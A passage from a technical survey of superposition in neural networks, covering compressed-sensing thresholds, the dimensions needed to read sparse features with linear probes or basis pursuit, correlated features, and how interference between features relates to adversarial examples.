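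2e k log(n/(d√π))

which is larger by a factor of up to e, about 2.7. Donoho and Tanner argue that the threshold for nearly all supports is the one that matters in practice, because the rare failures between the two thresholds don't show up in experiments. Their tests with random-sign matrices also agreed with this threshold.

Knowing that no feature value is negative can help. With three directions in a plane, the decoder restricted to non-negative values correctly recovered two features that both had value t. Ordinary basis pursuit would instead return the third feature at −t, because that gives the same activation vector with a smaller sum of absolute values, t instead of 2t.

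For random dictionaries, knowing that the features are non-negative helps less as n/d grows. When d is half of n, basis pursuit typically recovers up to 0.56d active features with a non-negativity constraint and 0.38d without it. When n is much larger than d, the threshold is 2k log(n/d) measurements in both cases, and the threshold for recovering every support changes only by a factor of 2 inside the logarithm. Specially designed measurements can do far better. Blanchard and colleagues note that 2k + 1 of them are enough for non-negative vectors if the measurements are exact.

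### The constants in the running example

For n = 1,000,000 and k = 100, k log(n/k) is about 920, and doubling it gives about 1,840. The other results give figures from 200 to 58,000.

| Basis for the figure | Dimensions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic and exhaustive search | 200 | proved necessary and sufficient |
| Lower bound of Do Ba and colleagues with C = 1 | 218 | proved necessary for their accuracy standard |
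| k log(n/k) | 920 | convention; only the order of growth is proved |
| Basis pursuit on nearly all supports | 1,325 | proved threshold for large random dictionaries |
| 2k log(n/k) | 1,840 | convention |
| Basis pursuit on every support | 2,870 | proved in the limit; the true figure is somewhat higher |
| Basis pursuit, by Rudelson and Vershynin's bound | 12,500 | sufficient, apart from a small correction |
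| Basis pursuit, by way of the RIP | 44,000 | sufficient for large random dictionaries |
| Distinct activation vectors, by the proof of Baraniuk and colleagues | 58,000 | proved sufficient |

Donoho and Tanner quote Rudelson and Vershynin's bound, which has an explicit constant of 11.66. The 44,000 figure comes from combining the RIP bounds of Blanchard and colleagues with the best condition for basis pursuit they knew of. In 4,096 dimensions, the same calculation guarantees only seven active features. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the RIP gives much weaker guarantees than the polytope method, although the RIP applies to more decoders and handles noise.

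In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use the same n and k and say that non-linear recovery requires 920 dimensions, which is k log(n/k) with a constant of 1. That constant is too low for basis pursuit with a random dictionary, because by the phase-transition formula 920 dimensions typically allow only about 66 active features out of a million. Elsewhere they call a constant of 2 typical and credit it to Baraniuk and colleagues, whose theorem doesn't specify a constant. The phase transition justifies this constant better. A constant of 2 gives 1,840 dimensions, which exceeds the threshold for recovering nearly all supports but not the higher threshold for recovering every support.

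With 4,096 dimensions, a random dictionary is well above the first threshold and typically allows about 370 active features. The formula for every support gives about 150, which is optimistic because the formula approaches the true threshold only slowly. The running example therefore fits comfortably for typical inputs and probably fits, with less room to spare, for all inputs. Both results require noise-free activations.

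The number of features matters much less than the number active at once. With 100 active, going from one million features to ten million raises the typical threshold from 1,325 dimensions to about 1,730. With one million features, doubling the number active from 100 to 200 raises it to about 2,410.

### What the guarantee assumes

The decoder must be given the dictionary, and the dictionary must be suitable. Barin Pacela and colleagues stress that learning the dictionary from activation vectors is a separate problem. Even for a known dictionary, nobody can check the RIP directly at this scale, because it is a condition on every set of 2k directions. Blanchard and colleagues knew of no exact computation of RIP constants except for small matrices.

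A trained dictionary may easily lack the property. If the directions of two related features, such as two breeds of dog, have a cosine similarity of 0.95, then δ is at least 0.95 even at order 2. When one breed is active with value 1, swapping it for the other moves the activation vector by only 0.32, compared with 1.41 for orthogonal directions, so a fairly small error could make the decoder identify the wrong breed.

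Lacking the RIP doesn't always prevent recovery, however. Multiplying the measurements by any invertible matrix leaves the information in them unchanged, a fact that Do Ba and colleagues use. A large component common to all the feature directions would violate the RIP, because the sum of 100 directions would be far too long. Shrinking that component with an invertible linear map can restore the property, and basis pursuit gives the same exact solutions before and after. The component does change the effect of noise, because the map stretches or shrinks the noise too.

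The vector z must also be sparse or nearly sparse, and k must count every feature with a non-negligible value. A researcher who counts only the strongest 100 features may apply the theorem with too small a k.

Finally, the decoder has to solve an optimisation problem for each input. Iterative methods such as ISTA, which Barin Pacela and colleagues describe, start with all feature values at zero and repeatedly adjust them to reduce the mismatch with h, setting small values to zero each time. In the running example, each step multiplies by a matrix with 4 billion entries and then by its transpose. A linear probe or the next layer of a network does far less computation, so the guarantees for basis pursuit don't apply to either.

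## What does it cost to read every feature with a fixed linear probe?

A neuron in the next layer computes one inner product with the activation vector, adds a bias and applies a simple function, and a researcher's linear probe does no more than that. Elhage and colleagues argued that giving each feature its own direction lets such a neuron pick out the feature in a single step. Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a layer needs for every feature to be readable this way.

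### Representation and accessibility

In their framework, a feature is a function that assigns a number to every input text, whether or not any model represents it. On top of linear representation (h = Az), linear accessibility requires that every feature i has a probe bᵢ, a fixed vector whose inner product with h comes close to zᵢ. With the probes as the columns of a second d-by-n matrix B, the requirement is

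|(BᵀAz)ᵢ − zᵢ| < ε

for every feature i and every k-sparse z with entries between −1 and 1. The error must stay below ε for each feature separately, and for every set of k active features, however unlikely. In return, the designer may choose A and B together in the most favourable way, as long as they stay the same for all inputs.

Any tolerance above 1 is trivial, because an all-zero probe meets it. The running example still uses ε = 0.5.

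### Two vectors for each feature

The probes only need each ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ to be near 1 and the interference terms ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ to be small, so the feature directions themselves may overlap. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a feature for cats and one for happiness. Suppose their directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with cosine similarity 0.6. The probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) then read both features without error, because each probe has an inner product of 1 with its own feature's direction and 0 with the other's.

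The difference between a feature's direction and its probe matters to anyone who wants to change the feature as well as read it. Adding the cat direction to the activation vector raises the cat reading by 1 and does not change the happiness reading. Adding the cat probe raises the cat reading by 1.56 and lowers the happiness reading by 0.94. Garg and colleagues suggest that the same distinction explains why a sparse autoencoder's encoder and decoder weights can differ for a single feature. The encoder weights read the feature and the decoder weights write it, so neither set is the "true" direction.

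Their construction with shared components, in which all the directions are nearly parallel, is an extreme case of this. For any small δ, they can make the cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its own probe about δ, and the similarity between different features' directions about 1 − δ. This multiplies the number of dimensions needed by a constant factor, which may be large. For δ = 0.1, the shared vector is three times as long as the original directions, and the proof needs a coherence 16 times smaller, which requires 256 times as many dimensions.

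Such arrangements require long vectors. If no direction or probe is longer than γ, the cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its probe must be at least (1 − ε)/γ². With γ = 1 and ε close to 0, each probe must nearly coincide with its direction, and the directions of different features must be nearly orthogonal. These restrictions weaken as the tolerance ε grows. With γ still at 1, the bound allows two directions to have a cosine similarity a little above 0.5 at ε = 0.1, and any similarity at ε = 0.5.

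When features outnumber dimensions, separate probes can't remove all the interference. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that the Welch bound applies to them too, provided that each probe is scaled to give 1 on its own feature. Without that condition, shrinking the probes could make the interference arbitrarily small, but it would shrink the readings too. In the running example, some probe must therefore have an interference term of at least 0.0156, whatever A and B are.

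### Dimensions that are enough

The upper bound uses the simplest choice, B = A with unit-length directions. By the kμ argument, this choice meets the requirement if all overlaps in the dictionary are below ε/k.

Random sign directions have overlaps below μ with probability at least 1 − δ when d is (2/μ²)(2 log n + log(1/δ)). Substituting μ = ε/k gives

d = (2k²/ε²)(2 log n + log(1/δ))

which is of order k² log n for a fixed tolerance. The square arises because each overlap has to shrink in proportion to k, while random overlaps shrink only in proportion to 1/√d. Because n enters only through its logarithm, Garg and colleagues take the bound as theoretical support for superposition.

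For the running example, with ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 2.6 million dimensions. That is more than the one million needed to give every feature its own orthogonal direction. With 100 features active at once, the random construction saves dimensions only when n is above about 2.7 million. A billion features would need about 3.7 million dimensions instead of a billion.

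A designed dictionary needs fewer dimensions. The Reed–Solomon construction with polynomials of degree at most 2 over the field with 401 elements gives 401³ directions, about 64 million, in 401² = 160,801 dimensions. Any two of these directions overlap by at most 2/401, just below the limit of 0.005. So 160,801 dimensions are enough for the running example, but that is still about 39 times the 4,096 available.

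### Why about k² dimensions are necessary

The upper bound does not rule out a choice of A and B that needs far fewer dimensions. The nearly parallel arrangement shows that overlapping feature directions are harmless if the probes suit them, so proving a lower bound takes more than showing that some directions must overlap. Garg and colleagues therefore work with the n-by-n matrix C = BᵀA, whose entry in row i and column j is ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩.

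Suppose A and B meet the requirement. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the requirement implies that the diagonal entry ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ is within ε of 1. If k other features are active instead, each with value 1, it implies that the sum of their k entries in row i has absolute value less than ε. The proof shows that some row violates this second condition whenever d is too small.

An off-diagonal entry is large if its absolute value is above ε/k. One row with 2k large entries is enough, because at least k of them have the same sign by the pigeonhole principle. If the k corresponding features are active together, their interference terms can't cancel, so they add up to more than ε.

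The large entries come from Alon's lower bound on the rank of matrices close to the identity. The rank of C is at most d. Applied to C as a whole, Alon's bound would yield only a single large entry, and a limit of order log n that does not depend on k. Garg and colleagues instead apply it to every smaller matrix that consists of the rows and columns of r chosen features, with r = n/(4k + 1). Each of these also has rank at most d. If one of them had no large off-diagonal entry, its rank would have to be at least

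α (1 − ε)² k² log(r) / (ε² log(k(1 − ε)/ε))

where α is an unspecified positive constant. If d is below this value, every set of r features therefore includes two that interfere strongly.

The next step turns this into a count. Draw a graph with one vertex for each feature, and join i and j if either ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ or ⟨bⱼ, aᵢ⟩ is large. Every set of r vertices then contains at least one edge. Turán's theorem limits how many edges a graph can have if no r of its vertices are all joined to each other. Applied to the pairs that are not joined here, it shows that at least

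n²/(2r) − n/2

pairs are joined. Each joined pair puts at least one large entry somewhere in the n rows of C, so some row has at least n/(2r) − 1/2 of them. With r = n/(4k + 1), this is exactly 2k, which completes the contradiction. For a fixed tolerance, d must therefore be at least of order

(k²/log k) log(n/k)

The upper and lower bounds differ only by logarithmic factors. The number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as k² with a fixed linear read-out, but only in proportion to k, up to a logarithmic factor, with basis pursuit.

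### Thresholds, biases and ReLU

Many features are binary, either present or absent. Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to probes that only have to tell these two cases apart. Each feature i has its own threshold tᵢ, and ⟨bᵢ, h⟩ must be above tᵢ exactly when the feature is active. The probe can report the wrong value as long as that value is on the correct side of the threshold.

The input with no active features gives a reading of 0, so tᵢ can't be negative. The input with only feature i active gives a reading above tᵢ, so we can rescale the probe and tᵢ together to make that reading 1, which puts tᵢ below 1. If k other features each have an inner product above 1/k with the probe, activating them makes the reading exceed 1 even though feature i is inactive. The rest of the proof is as before.

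Their write-up covers the case where the k aligned entries are positive. If the entries are negative, the input must include feature i itself, which leaves room for only k − 1 others. Raising the cut-off from 1/k to 1/(k − 1) ensures that these others lower the reading from 1 to below 0, so the probe misses an active feature. This changes only the constants.

Adding a bias and a non-decreasing activation function such as ReLU does not improve on a linear probe with a threshold. If a neuron applies such a function to ⟨bᵢ, h⟩ plus a bias, and its output is positive exactly when feature i is active, then ⟨bᵢ, h⟩ must be larger on every input with the feature than on any input without it. A threshold on ⟨bᵢ, h⟩ would therefore work equally well, so the same lower bound applies to a single layer of these neurons.

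This fits the earlier example of two features in one dimension, where ReLU raised R² from 1/2 to nearly 1. ReLU improved the estimated values but not detection, because the rule "h is above 1/2" already identifies the first feature when at most one feature is active. The result covers only a single layer that treats each reading separately. Garg and colleagues leave two-layer decoders as an open problem.

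### The figure of 20,000 dimensions

Barin Pacela and colleagues apply the lower bound to a million features with 100 active and conclude that linear recovery requires about 20,000 dimensions. That figure is (k²/log k) log(n/k) with a constant factor of 1, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant, which depends on the tolerance and on the constant α in Alon's rank bound. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Chawin and Haviv, 2025) uses the same rank bound to prove that certain problems about filling in missing matrix entries are hard, and it also leaves the bound's constant unspecified.

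The running example also fails a condition of the theorem. Alon's bound applies to a matrix of size r only if the permitted off-diagonal entries are larger than about 1/√r. Garg and colleagues ensure this by requiring

ε > √5 k^1.5/√n

For n = 1,000,000 and k = 100, the right-hand side is 2.24, more than twice the tolerance at which the problem becomes trivial. For the condition to hold at ε = 0.5, n would have to exceed 20 million with k still at 100, or k would have to be at most 36 with n still at a million.

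Garg and colleagues regard the condition as minor because they are mainly interested in k up to order log n. Shi and colleagues include that limit on k when they restate the theorem, and they also require a tolerance below 1/2 and a sufficiently large n. In the running example, log n is 13.8, so k = 100 is well outside this range.

The version for binary features has a similar gap. Its only stated condition is that k is less than √n, which the running example meets. But its proof applies Alon's bound with off-diagonal entries of 1/k to matrices of size n/(4k + 1), which is valid only if n is greater than k²(4k + 1). For k = 100, n must exceed 4.01 million. So the argument as written doesn't cover the running example in either version.

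### A bound without an unknown constant

A different argument by Borobia and colleagues does cover the running example. It applies to binary features and allows any dictionary, probes and thresholds.

When features outnumber dimensions, a feature's direction is usually a weighted sum of the others, and there are many ways to choose the weights. The smallest possible sum of their squares is hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = aᵢᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ is the feature's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that is low for features whose directions are easy to build from the rest. The leverages of all n features add up to d, so at least one feature has a leverage no higher than d/n. In the running example, that is 0.0041. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of the n − 1 weights for this feature sum to at most

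√((n − 1)hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ))

which is 64.1 here. Moving the negative weights to the other side gives an equation of the form

aᵢ + u₁a₁ + u₂a₂ + … = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …

in which every uⱼ and vⱼ is between 0 and 1, the sums on both sides leave out feature i, and the u's and the v's each add up to at most 64.1. Because of these limits, the left side is an average of activation vectors from inputs in which feature i is active with at most 65 others. The right side is an average of activation vectors from inputs in which at most 65 features are active and feature i is not.

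A linear probe's reading of an average of inputs is the average of its readings of those inputs. If some threshold separated the inputs with feature i from those without it, the probe's reading of the left side would be above the threshold and its reading of the right side would be below it. But the two sides are the same vector, so no such threshold exists. In 4,096 dimensions, any dictionary of a million features therefore has at least one feature that a fixed linear probe can't read correctly on every input with up to 66 active features.

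In general, some feature fails whenever

d ≤ n(k − 1)² / (n − 1 + (k − 1)²)

provided that d is at most half of n. For k = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the right-hand side is just under 9,706. When n is much larger than k², it is close to (k − 1)², so this bound also grows quadratically but lacks the logarithmic factor of Garg and colleagues.

The bound also applies to their original requirement at ε = 0.5, since readings within 0.5 of the true value separate 0 from 1. It also covers the cases where the proof of their binary theorem fails. In those cases, n is between k² and roughly 4k³, so log(n/k) is between log k and a little over 2 log k. Their bound is then of order k², which the leverage argument proves.

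The minimum width for linear access in the running example is therefore between 9,706 and 160,801 dimensions. Barin Pacela and colleagues are right that 4,096 dimensions are too few, but 20,000 is not an established minimum.

### Exact limits for small dictionaries

For a known dictionary, Borobia and colleagues can compute each feature's exact limit by solving one linear program. They did this for random dictionaries and for small networks they trained on synthetic sparse features, with twice as many features as dimensions. Each feature can be read with some probe and threshold as long as the number of active features is below the limit in the table.

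| Dimensions | Random dictionary | Trained on fourth-power error | Trained on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 8.9 | 10.5 | 1.1 |

The limit for random dictionaries grows almost exactly as √d, which agrees with the required dimension growing as the square of the number of active features. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors heavily, raised the limit at every width, but the advantage over random dictionaries shrank between 200 and 400 dimensions. Networks trained on the usual squared error had at least one feature that no probe can read reliably once two features are active. Borobia and colleagues attribute this to directions of very unequal length, because a very short direction is easy to build from the others. The limit describes only the worst feature, so most features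 in these networks may be much easier to read.

They also examined 40 matrices from published models: 24 sparse autoencoder dictionaries and 16 weight matrices that write to a model's main activation vector. The leverage bound guarantees a failure in these matrices at between 13 and 45 active features, 4 to 40 fewer than in a random dictionary of the same shape. A trained dictionary can therefore be worse than a random one by this measure. However, the calculation cannot exclude learned directions that never become active on real data, so these directions still affect the result.

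### A ReLU layer that reuses the feature directions

In the results so far, the designer can choose the probes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a more restricted decoder, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, on binary inputs x. The dictionary W also supplies the probes, so only the bias b is free. The decoder succeeds if its outputs are positive for exactly the active features.

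For any given W, they determine exactly how many active features the decoder can handle in the worst case. The bias for feature i has to cancel the largest positive interference that k other features can produce. It must also leave the reading positive when feature i is active together with the k − 1 features that lower its reading the most. A suitable bias exists exactly when, for every i, the following two sums together are less than ‖wᵢ‖²:

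- the k largest positive inner products of wᵢ with other directions;
- the absolute values of its k − 1 most negative inner products.

Anyone who knows W can check this by sorting each feature's inner products, which is far easier than checking the restricted isometry property. For the three directions in a plane, every inner product is −1/2. The total is 1/2 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3, so the limit is two active features, which matches the hand calculation.

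A simpler quantity, k′, comes within a factor of 2 of the exact limit. It is the largest number for which each direction's k′ − 1 largest absolute inner products with the other directions add up to less than ‖wᵢ‖². The exact limit is at most k′ and at least k′/2, rounded down. It can reach k′ when all the inner products between different directions are negative, as in the plane, because an inactive feature then never receives positive interference.

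For a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 90%,

½√(d/log(40n²)) ≤ k′ ≤ (3/2)√(5d)

up to rounding. The guaranteed sparsity is of order √(d/log n), which matches the k² log n dimensions in the upper bound of Garg and colleagues. The constants leave a wide range for the running example: the theorem guarantees two active features and excludes more than 215. The sorting criterion gives a sharper estimate. If the overlaps follow a normal distribution, a random dictionary of this size can handle about six.

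Equiangular tight frames, whose directions all overlap equally, do better. For frames with n greater than d + 1, the exact limit is half of

√(d(n − 1)/(n − d))

after rounding the square root up and the half down. This is of order √d, with no logarithm. It doesn't contradict the lower bound of Garg and colleagues, because a frame in d dimensions has at most d(d + 1)/2 directions. With n so limited and k of order √d, log(n/k) is proportional to log k, and the logarithms in their bound cancel.

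For the running example, the formula gives 32 active features, less than a third of the 100 required. But no such frame exists for this n and d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite a classical result that the reciprocal of the overlap must be an odd integer unless n is d + 1 or 2d, and here the reciprocal would be 64.13.

In a smaller frame of 50 directions in 25 dimensions, every overlap is 1/7 in absolute value, so the formula guarantees correct readings for up to three active features, even in the worst case. Some inputs with more active features can also be read correctly. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with six active features in such a frame, and the decoder with a bias of −6/7 identifies all six without a false alarm. For some inputs with four active features, no bias reads every feature correctly, but a guarantee for one fixed set of active features, such as the one Vompa proves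 for random dictionaries, doesn't have to cover all such inputs at once.

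## Does the quadratic cost apply to typical inputs?

A fixed linear read-out needs nearly k² dimensions because, on a tiny share of possible inputs, the interference from all k active features pushes one reading in the same direction. On most inputs, some of the interference is positive and some is negative, so it largely cancels.

### How random interference adds up

Suppose the feature directions are random unit vectors and each feature's probe is its own direction. Each overlap ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ then has mean 0 and variance 1/d. Because the variances of independent terms add, k active features with value 1 cause an error with variance k/d and standard deviation √(k/d).

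In the running example, the standard deviation of the error is 0.16, while the worst-case bound kμ is 11.6. The bound grows in proportion to k, but the typical error grows only as √k. The number of dimensions needed to keep the typical error constant is therefore proportional to k instead of k².

A logarithm enters because all million readings have to be right at once. Vompa proves that

Pr(|error in feature i| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/(2k))

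This has the same form as the bound on the overlap of two random directions, with a variance of k/d in place of 1/d. Adding these probabilities over all n features keeps the chance of any error of size ε below δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) log(2n/δ)

The lemma assumes that feature directions are drawn independently and uniformly from the sphere and that feature values lie between −1 and 1. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the running example needs about 15,300 dimensions, compared with 2.6 million for random directions under the coherence argument. Increasing the total number of features to ten million would raise the requirement only to about 17,100 dimensions, but increasing the number of active features to 200 would double it to about 30,600.

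Noise in the activations uses up part of the tolerance. If each coordinate of h has independent noise with standard deviation σ, every reading gains an error with standard deviation σ, because the probe has length 1. Vompa reserves a fraction α of ε for noise and leaves the rest for interference. σ must then be at most of order αε/√log(2n/δ), so the permitted noise shrinks slowly as features are added. The interference condition becomes stricter by a factor of 1/(1 − α)².

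If the tolerance is split evenly between Gaussian noise and interference, the running example would need about 63,000 dimensions and a σ of at most 0.04. This fixed split wastes tolerance, because the variances of noise and interference add and either can use what the other leaves free. Vompa calls this budget borrowing. With a shared tolerance, about 20,000 dimensions are enough for the same noise.

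### Which supports the theorem covers

Vompa's theorem applies to a support chosen before the dictionary is drawn at random. For each support, at most 1% of dictionaries fail. But different dictionaries may fail for different supports, so the theorem does not imply that any single dictionary works for all supports. In 15,300 dimensions, the 100 random directions that overlap most with a given probe would still add up to an error of about 3.

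The theorem does imply that most dictionaries work for most supports. If the supports are also random and independent of the dictionary, the average failure rate is at most 1%, so at least 90% of dictionaries work for at least 90% of supports.

Extending the same argument to every support brings back the quadratic growth in the required dimension. The sum of probabilities must then include all 10⁴⁴² supports, which raises the logarithm in the formula from 19 to about 1,037. For features with value 1, the required dimension becomes about 830,000. This is tighter than the 2.6 million from coherence, but it grows in the same way, because the logarithm of the number of supports is roughly k log(n/k) and the formula multiplies it by another k.

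### What happens in 4,096 dimensions

Vompa tested the theory on random dictionaries of 512 to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 2 to 24 features active and 40,000 trials per combination. An estimate that treats interference as normally distributed matched the observed failure rate more closely as failures became rarer, down to a rate of 0.25%. Below that, there were too few failures to measure reliably. These dictionaries are far smaller than the running example, but sums of more random overlaps should be closer to a normal distribution.

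Under the normal approximation, the decoder makes many errors when the running example has only 4,096 dimensions. Suppose every active feature has value 1 and the decoder reports a feature as present if its reading exceeds 0.5. This threshold is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so an absent feature exceeds it with a probability of about 0.0007. With a million features, that makes about 700 false positives per input, seven times the number of active features. The decoder misses active features much less often, about one in every 15 inputs.

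Absent features outnumber active ones by 10,000 to 1, so a higher threshold works better. At 0.74, the decoder makes about one false positive and misses about five of the 100 active features. If many active features had values well below 1, a threshold this high would miss too many of them.

Fewer active features also help. The table compares how many can be active in 4,096 dimensions when a random dictionary holds a million features.

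| Decoder and standard | Active features |
|---|---|
| Own-direction probes with biases, correct on every input | about 6 |
| Own-direction probes, 1% chance of any error of 0.5 | 26 |
| Own-direction probes, one false positive on average | 45 |
| Basis pursuit, correct on nearly all supports | 370 |

Many networks rescale each activation vector to a fixed length before passing it to the next layer. Vompa points out that this leaves the ratio of signal to interference unchanged. But rescaling does change the errors that a fixed threshold makes. If the rescaled length is √d, random interference always has a standard deviation of about 1, and a feature's reading is √(d/k) when k equally strong features are active. More active features then cause more misses, while the false-positive rate stays the same.

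### A fixed dictionary with random inputs

A trained network uses one dictionary for many inputs, so it is natural to fix the dictionary and draw the inputs at random. Ivanitskiy and colleagues do this for binary features, each active independently with probability p = k/n, so k is now the expected number of active features. They decode with the same ReLU layer as in their worst-case results.

For unit-length directions, each feature's bias subtracts 1/2 plus the average interference that the feature receives. The output is then positive for exactly the active features if every feature's interference differs from its average by less than 1/2. Bernstein's inequality, which bounds a sum of independent terms using both their variance and their maximum size, limits the probability of a deviation of 1/2 or more for each feature. Adding these probabilities over all n features completes the proof.

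The variance is easy to find if the dictionary is tight, which means that its directions cover the space evenly. The squared inner products of any direction with the whole dictionary then sum to n/d. Multiplying by p gives a variance of at most k/d, the same as before, although the directions no longer have to be random. The theorem guarantees the correct support with probability at least 1 − δ if

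k ≤ d × (1/(8 log(2n/δ)) − μ/6)

When the coherence μ is much smaller than 1/log n, the expected number of active features can be of order d/log n. The worst-case limit for the same decoder is of order √d.

The theorem's constants are too weak to help with the running example. At δ = 0.01 the first term in the brackets is 0.0065, so μ has to be below 0.039, but a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.116. Even for a dictionary at the Welch bound, the guarantee would cover only about 16 active features. The coherence term allows for cases where a few large overlaps dominate the sum, so the decoder may do much better than the theorem guarantees.

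For typical inputs, a designed dictionary has little advantage over a random one. Shi and colleagues show that the eigenvalue argument behind the Welch bound also gives a lower bound on the average squared overlap. When n is much larger than d, this bound is about 1/d, which random directions already achieve. In the running example, the best possible dictionary would reduce the average interference variance by only 0.4%. Design can still lower the largest overlaps, which matter for worst-case inputs.

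### Features that occur together

Real features are not independent, since a text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. Vompa's lemma still holds when feature values depend on each other in any way, as long as the directions do not depend on the values. But in a trained network they probably do, because training adjusts the directions to the data. If ten active features each have an overlap of 0.1 with a related but absent feature, they add 1 to its reading, as much as if that feature were present.

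Unequal feature values cause a different problem. The standard deviation of the interference is the length of z divided by √d, so strong features make weak ones hard to read. To detect a feature with value 0.1 among 99 others with value 1, the tolerance has to be about 0.05 instead of 0.5. The lemma then requires about 1.5 million dimensions, which is more than the number of features.

Interference between related features can also be useful. Suppose two words always appear together. A layer can give them the same direction, with length 1/√2. When both are present, each word contributes 1/2 to its own reading and 1/2 to the other's, so both readings are 1. The two words take up one dimension, and their directions have half the total squared length of two separate unit vectors. Weight decay, a common training method that penalizes large weights, therefore favours such arrangements.

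Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, looked for this effect in data with realistic correlations. They removed very common words such as "the" from a collection of Wikipedia articles and used the 10,000 most frequent remaining words as features. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to compress and reconstruct these inputs.

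The word "Beatles" shows the effect. The network hardly reconstructed it when it was the only active feature, but on real text, R² for "Beatles" and for the band members' surnames was above 0.5. In 81% of the test samples that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. When similar words appeared without it, the negative bias and ReLU suppressed the false positive.

The directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months often occur in the same text. No two were at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. "December" added to the reading of "Christmas", but when all twelve months were present, their contributions almost cancelled.

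Not every word benefited in this way. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder reached an R² of 0.5 for only the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder to reach it. Related words also formed clear clusters in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

The typical-case formula can therefore be too pessimistic about familiar combinations of features, and it can also be too optimistic about unfamiliar ones. A reading that depends on context is less reliable when the context is missing. The "Beatles" reading fails the standard of Garg and colleagues because that standard includes inputs with a single active feature. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", which a network can represent correctly only if it does not rely on the features that usually appear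 with "Christmas".

Correlated features do not always have similar directions. In a small classification task that Stevinson and colleagues studied, pairs of correlated features ended up at right angles, which kept them from interfering with each other. Prieto and colleagues do not fully explain when each arrangement occurs, and their inputs are lists of words, which are much simpler than the features inside a language model.

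### What an adversary can do

An adversary who knows the dictionary can choose the support after the dictionary is fixed, whereas Vompa's theorem fixes the support first. In the running example, each feature has a few neighbours whose overlap with it is around 0.07. Activating seven or eight of an absent feature's neighbours at value 1 raises its reading to about 0.5, enough for a false positive. A random support would almost never include all of these neighbours.

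An adversary who can make small changes to every feature value needs even less. In a tight dictionary, changes with a total Euclidean length r can shift a reading by up to r√(n/d), compared with r if all the directions were at right angles. In the running example, √(n/d) is 15.6, so changes with a total length of 0.032, or about 0.00003 per feature, can shift a reading by 0.5.

A better decoder would stop only the first of these attacks. Basis pursuit can identify the seven or eight features correctly, because its guarantee covers every sufficiently sparse input. But the million small changes move the activation vector by exactly 0.5aᵢ, just as feature i would at half strength, so no decoder can distinguish the two.

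Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that interference helps to explain adversarial examples, inputs an attacker has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. They also write that compressed sensing guarantees recovery only under random conditions, not adversarial ones. That is true of the typical-case theorems for linear read-outs, but not of basis pursuit with a suitable dictionary.

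Elhage and colleagues had already tested this idea in their toy model, using the second kind of attack. They allowed changes of up to 10% of the average input's length and calculated the most damaging change for each feature directly from the weights. As the features became sparser and the model began to store more of them than it had dimensions, its vulnerability more than tripled, closely tracking the number of features per dimension.

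Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. With a more conventional attack, vulnerability dropped temporarily when the features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. Models they trained on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In a similar experiment, Elhage and colleagues could eliminate superposition completely only with attacks of 80% of the input's length.

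### Controlled experiments on classifiers

In these toy models, the amount of superposition changes because input sparsity changes, and sparsity could also affect vulnerability in other ways. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the amount of superposition more directly. Their network received several numbers as evidence for each class and had to name the class with the largest total. A narrow linear layer in the middle forced the classes to share dimensions. Because the correct answer follows from the inputs, the researchers could check that an attack had fooled the network without changing the correct class.

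The most effective attack can be derived from the weights. To turn class s into class t, the attacker changes each input in proportion to the inner product of its direction with w_t − w_s, where w_t and w_s are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. This also changes the evidence for unrelated classes whose directions overlap with w_t − w_s. A standard attack algorithm that follows the gradient of the network's error found almost the same changes. Their cosine similarity with the derived changes was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random changes.

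When the layer had one dimension per class, the class directions were at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The next table shows the percentage of inputs that networks still classified correctly under attack as the number of classes increased.

| Width of the narrow layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
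| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The experiments also suggest why an attack on one network often works on another. With independent inputs, networks that started from different random weights arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Correlations that can make interference helpful on ordinary inputs can therefore also make it easier for an attacker to predict.

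### How far this extends to deep networks

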